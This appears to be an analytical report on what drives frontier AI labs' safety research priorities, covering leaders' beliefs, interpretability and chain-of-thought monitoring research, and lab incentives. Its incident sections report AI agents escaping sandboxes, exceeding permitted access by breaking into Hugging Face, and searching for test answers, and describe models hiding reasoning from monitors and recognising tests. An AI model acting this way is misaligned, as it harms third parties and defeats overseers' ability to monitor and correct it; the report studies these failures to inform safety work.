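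Shah and colleagues are mostly researchers, though they include Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind. They explain how to divide a safety budget but not how big it should be. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind had extended its safety framework by mid-2026 to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, supported Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026.

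### OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI warned that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, but it was very optimistic about addressing the danger. RLHF depends on people being able to judge a model's output, so OpenAI expected it to fail with systems much smarter than people. The company planned to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a human, run it on vast amounts of compute, and use it to align stronger systems.

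The work had three parts. Researchers would use AI to help judge tasks too difficult for people and study how models generalise from them. They would automate the search for bad behaviour and for worrying patterns inside the model. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods detected the misalignment. OpenAI pledged the team a large amount of compute and set a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problems, describing alignment as "a tractable machine learning problem". A leader who shared Lund's view of the difficulty would probably not have set that deadline.

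OpenAI later gave more weight to learning from products. It explained in a 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, that it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive at a single dramatic moment, which was why it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and thought the way to make the next one safe was to release the current one and learn from how people used it. This belief favours evaluations and monitoring real use. It also weakens the case for a separate safety research budget, because each product release counts partly as safety work.

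Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reported his concern that the statement favoured releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Mowshowitz objected in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the approach assumes AI will remain a tool under human direction. Gradual progress also doesn't require frequent releases. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities grow gradually too, but conclude only that they can test their methods on successive models, which a lab can do without releasing any of them.

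In 2026, a model that OpenAI had built for long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and concluded that the experience supported its belief in gradual deployment. A sceptic could as easily conclude that OpenAI should have had better evaluations before anyone used the model.

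By September 2026 the automated alignment researcher had become part of a larger project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards a full automated AI researcher, which could also work on alignment. In autumn 2025, OpenAI had set March 2028 as its target date for the full researcher. Its 2023 schedule had called for solving the core alignment problems by July 2027, eight months earlier. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a rare concrete example of a belief affecting priorities. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company could make its models better at mathematics research but has not prioritised this, because automating AI research and alignment research seems more urgent.

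This strategy makes the safety share hard to interpret. An automated researcher that improves both capability and alignment counts as capability research under Anthropic's rules and under Dean and Larsen's. A leader who comes to believe that only AI can solve alignment might therefore lower the measured safety share while trying to do more for safety. The strategy could also fail. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts fear self-improving AI, and Pachocki admits that progress on alignment may not keep up. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

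### From belief to budget

The argument that leaders' beliefs determine safety research priorities is that leaders who think AI risk is grave will fund a lot of safety research. This assumes that they control the budget, think research at their own lab reduces the risk, and see no better use for the money. If any of these assumptions is false, a worried leader could run a lab that does little safety research.

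Leaders' public statements strongly support the premise that they see AI as a grave risk, but such statements are easy to make. The Future of Life Institute found that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Shared worry also can't explain differences between labs. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risk was an important motive for founding all three leading labs. They still left company values out of their analysis of incentives, because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of research topics and because the labs might become more driven by profit.

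Leaders have less complete control of the budget than an organisation chart suggests. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist when he began co-leading its 2023 alignment effort, and OpenAI dissolved the team within a year. Researchers lower in the organisation also find their own uses for chips. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2 percent, but a 17.2 percent rise for other models offset about 85 percent of that loss. OpenAI's figures don't separate safety research from other work, but they do show that restricting a risky project doesn't automatically free its chips for safety.

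The premise that a lab's own research reduces the risk is mostly untested. In their rationales, none of the three labs estimates how much a given sum of money would lower the chance of catastrophe, which is the figure Reyes and Lund's decisions depend on. Pachocki doubts that people will soon develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalise without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, hiring more alignment theorists now might achieve little.

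The weakest step in the inference from leaders' worry about AI risk to spending on safety is the assumption that they see no better use for the money. Pachocki describes automating AI research as the only way for OpenAI to stay at the frontier. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a responsible lab pushes its rivals to copy its practices. He thinks this works best when the responsible lab is ahead, but concedes that a leading lab also speeds up the field. For leaders who hold these views, building a stronger model is also a way to gain influence over safety. Anthropic's leaders could therefore be deeply worried and still give safety only a small share of research compute. They might also think that their safety researchers have little use for more chips.

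### Elon Musk and xAI

xAI is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that worry is enough. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists him among the executives who supported Amodei's call to slow down in 2026. Yet the Future of Life Institute's experts gave his company a failing grade that summer. Besides the missing safety team, they found large gaps in xAI's evaluations and no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model. Mistral, a French developer whose leaders play down frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it, also failed. Two companies with opposite public views of the danger both ended up near the bottom.

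Musk may believe in a different remedy. When he launched xAI in 2023, he argued that an AI as curious as possible about the universe would want to preserve humanity, because people are interesting. If that is true, building a better truth-seeking model is the safety plan, and a separate safety team adds little. One would still expect xAI to publish research on whether curious models value people, but it has no papers on the Future of Life Institute's list.

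Another possible explanation comes from the frontier argument. xAI started years after its main rivals, and a founder who trusted only himself with powerful AI would want to catch up first and turn to safety later. If so, xAI's safety effort should grow as its models improve. The company's drop in the 2026 index suggests otherwise, though the missing survey answers may account for some of the drop. The simplest explanation is that Musk cares about the risk but cares more about other things, such as winning. That would also account for the small team, and outsiders can't rule it out.

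Whichever explanation is right, a leader's public alarm is not enough to produce much safety research. It could still make a difference at labs where the other premises hold. That effect is hard to isolate because nobody can observe xAI under an owner who had never worried about AI, and Anthropic also differs from xAI in its founders, staff and age.

### Anthropic's founders and interpretability

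The evidence that leaders shape the research mix is better, and the best example is interpretability. Anthropic produced 12 of the interpretability papers that Delaney and colleagues collected from the three labs, a total they give as 17 in one place and 19 in another. They suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain this large share better than incentives common to all AI companies.

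Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, worked on it at Google and then at OpenAI before he helped to found Anthropic. Amodei recalls that the founders decided to make interpretability central to the new company and to apply it to language models. By 2021 they were building the mathematics and software for it. Anthropic had no Claude customers then, so customer demand can't have started the programme. The founders may have thought from the beginning that interpretability could expose a deceptive model, but Anthropic didn't publish its full rationale until two years later.

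Other labs would probably have done some interpretability research anyway. OpenAI's 2023 plan included automated interpretability, and Google DeepMind had its own interpretability team. Olah and his colleagues plausibly changed how much of Anthropic's safety effort went into interpretability, but not necessarily the size of that effort. With different founders, the company might have put just as many people on robustness instead.

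Research teams can also outlast the reasons for creating them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on full reverse-engineering in December 2025, months after Amodei had promised that Anthropic would do more interpretability. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to changing direction if other work looked more promising. If it now keeps its emphasis on interpretability because the methods find real faults in models, it is following the evidence, but if it would keep that emphasis whatever the methods found, the priority comes from the founders' attachment to the work.

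### Do beliefs follow interests?

Each of these beliefs might be a rationalization for what the company wanted to do anyway. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 rationale, Matuschak complains that the rationale never discusses the incentives of the founders, funders or staff. He argues that all of them stand to gain from faster AI development, so a claim that they will resist those incentives needs a long defence. The belief that good safety research requires a frontier model deserves the most suspicion, because it justifies exactly what investors would want. OpenAI's belief that releases aid safety is nearly as convenient for the company.

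Anthropic's record gives critics some support. *Core views on AI safety* says that the company trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, then released it once public models had nearly caught up. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier. Anthropic later released models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier, and according to the post it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. Such a change could come from sincere leaders responding to rivals who had moved faster than expected, or from leaders who had found a profitable product.

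The founders can reply that they have made sacrifices for their beliefs. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022 and probably lost the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, since ChatGPT appeared that November. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices and sometimes doesn't.

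These sacrifices are evidence that leaders are sincere, but most of them are delays, which show that leaders will give up revenue for caution but don't show that they would give safety researchers more chips. A sacrifice can also benefit the company. Amodei reports that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Skilled researchers are scarce enough that a reputation for restraint may be worth more than the revenue it costs.

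Knowing when leaders formed a belief can help show whether commercial interest shaped it. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, well before he had a company to defend, so his worry about catastrophe doesn't seem to come from Anthropic's business interests. Anthropic's attitude to the frontier shifted after it had a model to sell, so judging by timing alone, that belief is harder to accept as sincere.

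Research with little commercial value provides another test of whether leaders' beliefs drive the mix of safety research. Delaney and colleagues identified three areas that companies have little incentive to pursue, now or later: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Together these accounted for only 3 of the 80 papers, which seems to count against the influence of beliefs. But a belief in short timelines could explain the neglect of safety by design, and with model organisms, a stated belief came before the work even though the commercial motive was weak. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it wanted to train dangerous traits into small models in order to study them. Few papers followed at first, but by 2026 its fellowship programme listed model organisms as a research area.

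The most useful evidence would come from a leader who changes his mind while the company's incentives stay the same. Amodei's change in September 2026 is close to such a case, and Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of research compute that July provides a baseline. If his beliefs determine the share, it should be clearly higher in 2027 when measured the same way. A rise would still be ambiguous, because Anthropic gained outside evaluators and filed for a stock market listing within weeks of his essay. A flat or falling share would be clearer evidence, and would count against the idea that his beliefs determine it.

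## Research results and safety incidents

A lab's safety research can change even when its leaders' beliefs don't, because researchers keep learning which methods work and which dangers have become real. If a team trying to detect deceptive models finds that another method works better than its current one and needs fewer resources, a sensible manager will move the team to that method. Nobody has to revise their view of AI risk or ask for a bigger budget. A break-in by one of the lab's own models can also raise a problem's priority. Such evidence mainly changes the mix of safety research. It increases safety's share of the lab's resources only if the new work draws chips or staff from outside safety research.

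### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

The best-documented case is a decision that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made in March 2025. In an earlier progress update, the company's researchers had named two main goals, both involving sparse autoencoders, a method for translating a model's internal numbers into concepts that people can recognise.

When a language model reads text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number usually contributes to many concepts, so people can't read the list directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that redescribes the list using a much larger dictionary of entries. It is trained to use only a few entries at a time while still rebuilding the original numbers accurately. Researchers hope each entry will then correspond to one recognisable thing, such as a question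 mark or a threat.

Nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to check the dictionary against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested it on a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user wants help to do harm. They compared it with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples, and the probe takes very little compute to run.

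The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 unfamiliar ones. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a model into complying, and the test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. Some harmless prompts contained nasty text within an innocent request, such as repeating it in capital letters. The researchers expected the autoencoder to handle the change better, because a detector built from a few real concepts should rely on fewer accidental patterns.

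Detectors built from the autoencoder's dictionary entries did worse than a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 entries fitted them and handled familiar prompts well, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also ran a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had apparently lost information that the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts.

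The autoencoder did help the team clean its data. One dictionary entry showed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. Fixing this also helped the linear probes, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoder.

Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being, but kept them as one tool among several. They planned to study differences between versions of a model, deceptive model organisms, and models that reason before they answer. They wrote that their own result would not have been enough to justify this change, but other groups had found similar weaknesses. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched several of the method's apparent advantages with simpler techniques. In *Takeaways from our recent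 work on SAE probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong competing method. Two members of the DeepMind team also worked on that study, so it was not fully independent confirmation. Anthropic's researchers, however, had found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders in detecting misuse of biology. Smith and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the evidence in their own task gathers at the end of the prompt, whereas Anthropic's detector benefited from clues spread throughout.

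Few other decisions by a lab give such good evidence of what determines safety research priorities. The people who made it gave its date and published the numbers behind it. They also had a stake in the opposite result, because they had put much of their own effort into the method. There is no record of a change in leaders' beliefs or the team's budget in the same months. The decision was small and moved people within interpretability, so a count of papers by category would miss it.

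### Understanding and usefulness

By December 2025 the team had expanded the decision into a programme. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) says the team moved over the previous year from reverse-engineering models to working directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are present-day problems that stand in for the ones it expects later. Researchers begin with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and the paper advises them to design new methods only when those fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites an Anthropic study of whether Claude Sonnet could tell a test from real use, in which steering (adding a chosen pattern to the model's activations) worked better than more complicated methods. Wiblin, who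 interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

Defenders of the older aim think this is the wrong test. One reader, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argued that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance by their uses, and asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model and then compete against methods that skip it, so projects survive if they do well on a benchmark, whether or not they explain anything.

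The design of the DeepMind test provides another argument for the older aim. A linear probe needs labelled examples. Researchers can collect thousands of harmful prompts, but nobody has a labelled collection of very capable AI systems secretly working against their developers. A method that needs no labels could in principle find a danger that nobody had thought to look for. Smith and colleagues accept this, but the surprises in their experiments were mostly about the dataset rather than the model.

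The comparison with Darwin is historically fair, but it would support almost any basic research, so it does little to help a manager choose between projects. It is also less persuasive at a lab that considers powerful AI plausible by 2030, as Google DeepMind does, than at one that expects it to take decades. The same disappointing result can therefore justify different decisions at labs with different timelines. Anthropic promised more interpretability research in 2025 despite expecting powerful AI even sooner, but it also had the more favourable biology result and founders with a long attachment to the field, so comparing the two labs can't show how much each factor mattered.

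### Why labs came to rely on written reasoning

Monitoring a model's written reasoning became a priority because it worked and cost little to develop. In 2024 OpenAI introduced models trained to write out their thinking before answering, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* recounts. This was meant to help the models solve harder problems, but people could also read the reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. A monitor, usually another AI model, can check it for plans to cheat or do damage. Mechanistic interpretability, the most promising alternative, had produced few practical techniques for supervising a model's behaviour.

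Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, urged labs to invest in monitoring models' written reasoning but warned that the method might be fragile. Early tests were encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring a model's reasoning worked better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs in almost every setting. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when researchers told them that a monitor was reading it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that developers publish standard tests of how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning.

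The finding also limited how labs trained their models. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. If the reward also depends on how acceptable the model's written reasoning looks, the model can learn to keep misbehaving while leaving signs of it out of that reasoning. OpenAI therefore tries not to grade the reasoning. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally graded it while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear harm and kept the policy. Avoiding this kind of training is a safety priority, but it would not show up in a headcount or a list of papers.

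### When the monitored models improve

By late 2026 the evidence was much less favourable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that many properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

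The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused in 64 percent of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of the total. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex operations. Still, the result shows that monitors that check only actions can miss escapes, and a lab would have to rely on such monitors if models' written reasoning stopped being informative.

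OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps to explain the decline. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Models get better at silent reasoning as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, and the first stage of training mainly aims to lower it. Some architectural changes also improve silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can strengthen a model's control over its written reasoning. A lab that never grades any reasoning would therefore still expect to lose some ability to monitor its models just by improving them.

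OpenAI's March finding went out of date within months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, for reasoning of roughly a thousand tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Even sound research on one generation of models can therefore be a poor guide to priorities for the next.

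Labs can respond by protecting written reasoning or by replacing it. Protecting it means giving up some capability. OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth, in which the model passes information back through some of its layers before writing the next token. According to Understanding AI, this seems to make a model smarter and cheaper to run, but it may also make the reasoning harder to follow. Pachocki answered that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI had its own evidence that monitoring reasoning was valuable, and wrote in 2025 that it might be one of the few effective ways to supervise superhuman models. The company still adopted a design that puts this monitoring at risk, even if the damage so far is small.

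Replacing reasoning monitors means more research on other forms of oversight. In May 2026, the UK institute AISI had already recommended investing in fallback methods, and OpenAI is investigating monitors that read activations. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to push perplexity below a set limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to reasoning monitors. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) notes that Anthropic is also discussing what should come after reasoning monitors.

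On this evidence, a project that teaches monitors to read reasoning more closely may be useful for only a model generation or two. Work on activations should stay useful for longer because it doesn't depend on what the model writes, but the labelling problem that limits linear probes would remain. Neither lab has published figures on how far it has shifted its researchers toward work on activations.

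### Early signs at OpenAI

Incidents, unlike experiments, can hurt people outside the lab. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The models were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task) got onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a service for downloading software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test.

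ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. The test had 989 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI also found that cheating had succeeded in earlier training runs and been reinforced.

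OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the break-in. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note in the package service asking other agents for a file. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team saw the messages and instances of forbidden access. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage, OpenAI took the compromised service offline on July 5 and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The break-in happened between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI didn't detect suspicious internal activity until July 19.

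People at OpenAI had seen the behaviour for about six weeks, but the company had not changed its priorities much. According to its technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages. To change priorities, a finding has to reach someone who can stop a run or reassign staff, and that person has to recognise what kind of problem it is. OpenAI had difficulty recognising this even after the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the episode mainly as a security issue and later as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Security engineers can close the hole in the package service, but it takes alignment research to find out why training produced agents that went looking for one.

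### What the companies changed

OpenAI responded with research and substantial containment measures. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, according to The Space Lab's *OpenAI Just Tightened AI Safeguards After the Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In August, Maundrill's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI was investing more in alignment and adding controls during training to discourage deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described frontier training with no live internet access and a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

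The company also expanded its monitoring. Activation probes look for suspicious patterns inside a model, other models then read its reasoning and actions, and investigating agents can examine the full record. The probes are similar to the detectors that outperformed sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind and need little compute. Smith and colleagues there had suggested using those detectors for this purpose. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of the Hugging Face records through the new system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September, the system detected a real escape to the internet within 15 minutes.

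The replay used records of agents that had written down much of their reasoning. A later model that writes down less could be harder to catch, so the investment that followed the incident depends partly on a method that OpenAI's researchers expect to weaken. The company has a strong reason to put more research into activation monitors, but the successful replay is only limited evidence that the present system will work on later models.

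This spending also doesn't raise the safety share of research, because monitoring every training run and keeping a sandbox secure are operations. The Space Lab estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than updating its weights. If runs that needed monitoring used a fifth of a lab's total compute, the monitors would take another 4 percent, about as much as the upper estimate for all of Anthropic's safety research. A lab could devote that much more compute to safety without adding any chips for studying why its models misbehave.

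It is also hard to say how much of the response was due to the Hugging Face break-in. In August OpenAI paused work on Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, because it found that Astra might reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also reorganised its safety work that summer. The break-in is the most natural explanation for the ban on live internet access during training and for the new monitoring of tests. The greater investment in alignment could have come from any of these events, and OpenAI does not say how large the increase was.

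ITPro reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their AI systems had also gone out of control. Maundrill points to a report that Claude had escaped a test and breached three companies. ITPro attributes the Anthropic and Meta incidents to misconfigurations at Irregular, an AI testing firm. A badly configured test is an operational problem, but a model that exploits the mistake also raises a question for alignment research.

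Cutting models off from the live internet, as OpenAI now does during frontier training, makes research harder because a model that can reach only an imitation of the internet may more easily recognise a test and behave well because it is being tested. Test recognition is already a problem. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs. Labs therefore have more reason to work on realistic simulations and on ways to detect when a model suspects a test. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the size of its safety teams, so outsiders can't tell whether either has moved researchers onto these problems.

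### Automated research and problems with a score

Automation makes some experiments much easier to run, which changes which problems look tractable. An AI agent can try an idea, check whether a metric improves and try again, but only where somebody has defined the metric. Research on the first stage of training can use perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce an avalanche of advances there as soon as 2027, much as it has in mathematics. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to make the full speed-up safe to use. One possible reason, which Pachocki doesn't give, is that alignment has no single score that researchers trust.

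An agent choosing between two research proposals has even less evidence, because a proposal's value may not become clear for years. In interpretability, for example, experienced researchers read the same disappointing results and still disagree about whether the older aim deserves more work.

Automation could therefore pull safety research toward problems with a score. Suppose a lab has 100 researcher-months and every problem, scored or unscored, takes ten. If the lab splits its time evenly, it solves five of each. Agents then cut the time to one month for a scored problem but only to nine for an unscored one. A manager who counts solved problems will now put everyone on scored ones, because a month of work solves nine times as many of them. But if only 20 scored problems are worth solving, they take 20 months, and the remaining 80 months are enough to solve almost nine unscored problems,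 up from five.

So the pull does harm only if labs keep finding new scores to improve, or if managers reward the number of results and ignore their importance. Both seem likely at companies with a publication record to defend, and the first is easy because anyone can turn a vague concern into a benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that automatically graded capability tests favour clearly defined tasks over messy real work, so progress on the tests can exceed progress on the job. Similarly, a small model's deception score could fall while a large model's tendency to deceive stayed the same.

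Agents that optimize a score may also raise it in unintended ways, as the agents at OpenAI did when they searched for their test answers. An automated alignment researcher with a badly designed measure of honesty could produce a model that scores well on the measure without being honest. Someone has to check the measure, which is more like judging proposals than running experiments. Labs therefore have reason to move experienced researchers from routine experiments to choosing problems and designing measures as automation spreads. No lab has published a breakdown of its researchers' time that would show whether this is happening.

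## Reputation, regulation and product value

Whether or not its leaders fear a catastrophe, a lab can also fund safety research to attract customers and recruits, satisfy a regulator or improve its product. Delaney and colleagues used these three incentives to explain what companies research and to forecast what they would continue to neglect. They finished in September 2024, so the labs' work since then is a fair test of the forecast.

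### How the incentives work

A lab with a good reputation for safety should find it easier to hire staff and sell its products. Safety research also guards against the kind of public failure Microsoft suffered when its Bing Chat chatbot took on a persona called Sydney and threatened users. Concern for reputation therefore gives labs a reason to favour work on failures that customers can see.

Regulation favours research that a lab can show to an official, such as evaluations, which produce test results. Unlearning could let a company remove one person's data, as European privacy law may require, without retraining the whole model. The prospect of regulation can also discourage some research. Better interpretability tools might encourage governments to demand explanations of AI decisions, which a company may not want to provide. But if such rules are coming anyway, the lab with the best tools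 gains an advantage over its rivals.

Usefulness is the most direct of the three. A model that makes fewer things up is safer and also easier to sell to a hospital. This table condenses the incentives that Delaney and colleagues found for eight lines of research:

| Line of research | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer unlawful answers | Large and immediate |
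| Interpretability | Weak with customers, helps hiring | Helps explain decisions, may invite rules | Indirect |
| Robustness | Fewer public failures | Helps in fields such as surgery | Opens high-stakes markets |
| Safety evaluations | Support safety claims if the model passes | Increasingly required | Some clues to better models |
| Power-seeking | Small for now | Hard to regulate | May reduce capability |
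| Model organisms | May cause alarm | May invite rules and liability | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | Blame is hard to assign | Rules are hard to write | Grows as agents spread |
| Safety by design | Little public interest | Too speculative to require | Unlikely soon |

The framework doesn't weight the three incentives. If two favour a line of research and the third discourages it, the table can't show whether a lab will pursue the work. The framework could therefore explain almost any outcome after the fact, which makes the forecast more informative than the explanation.

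The contrast in product value is clearest between research on human feedback and research on power-seeking. RLHF improves a product immediately, because customers prefer a model that understands their requests. Within human feedback, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour techniques that are ready to use over less mature ones such as debate. Research on power-seeking could make a product worse. An AI system that manages a supply chain has to make complex plans and pursue its goals persistently, which are the same tendencies that worry safety researchers. One proposed remedy keeps the system uncertain about what its user wants so that it has a reason to ask, but a customer who is paying for autonomy may not welcome the questions.

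However, the value of such research depends on what models are already doing. In 2024 there were few real examples of power-seeking, and Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would take more interest if their systems began to show it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 gained access nobody had given them. No business wants to run an agent that might do this to a supplier, so research on restraint now has a commercial use it lacked in 2024.

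### Recruitment

For alignment research, a lab's reputation among potential employees may matter most. A strong paper impresses technical researchers, who are scarce, while most customers never read an interpretability paper. A company that wanted only public goodwill could get it for less money through content filters or charitable grants. Delaney and colleagues offer the appeal to researchers as one possible reason for interpretability's large share of published work, alongside Anthropic's history.

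Critics see recruitment as a reason to distrust the research. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that labs use alignment work to look safety-conscious, which helps them avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers. Some of those engineers then help scale up the models. On this account, a small safety team could speed up capability research more than its size would suggest.

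Recruitment can also push a lab to fund safety research. Researchers who joined to work on safety may leave for a rival if the lab gives them no chips, so the lab has to fund at least some of that work to keep them. This would favour research that builds their reputation in the field, but would do little for jailbreak defences that the lab keeps secret. Amodei's report that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices fits this account, but he recruits for the company. Nobody has published data on how many candidates turn down a lab because of its safety record.

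### Three fields that companies were expected to neglect

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to pursue multi-agent safety, model organisms and safety by design. Their forecast was least accurate on multi-agent safety. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argued that general intelligence might first appear in groups of limited agents with complementary skills. It proposed keeping such agents in controlled markets, with rules for transactions, audits and a record of each agent's reputation. Eight months earlier, Shah and colleagues had left most multi-agent harms out of the same company's safety agenda.

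In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for outside researchers, funded jointly with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency. The stated reason was that millions of agents from different organisations would soon be negotiating and trading with one another. The sum is small for a frontier lab and comes from several funders, and it does not measure how many of Google DeepMind's own staff work on multi-agent safety.

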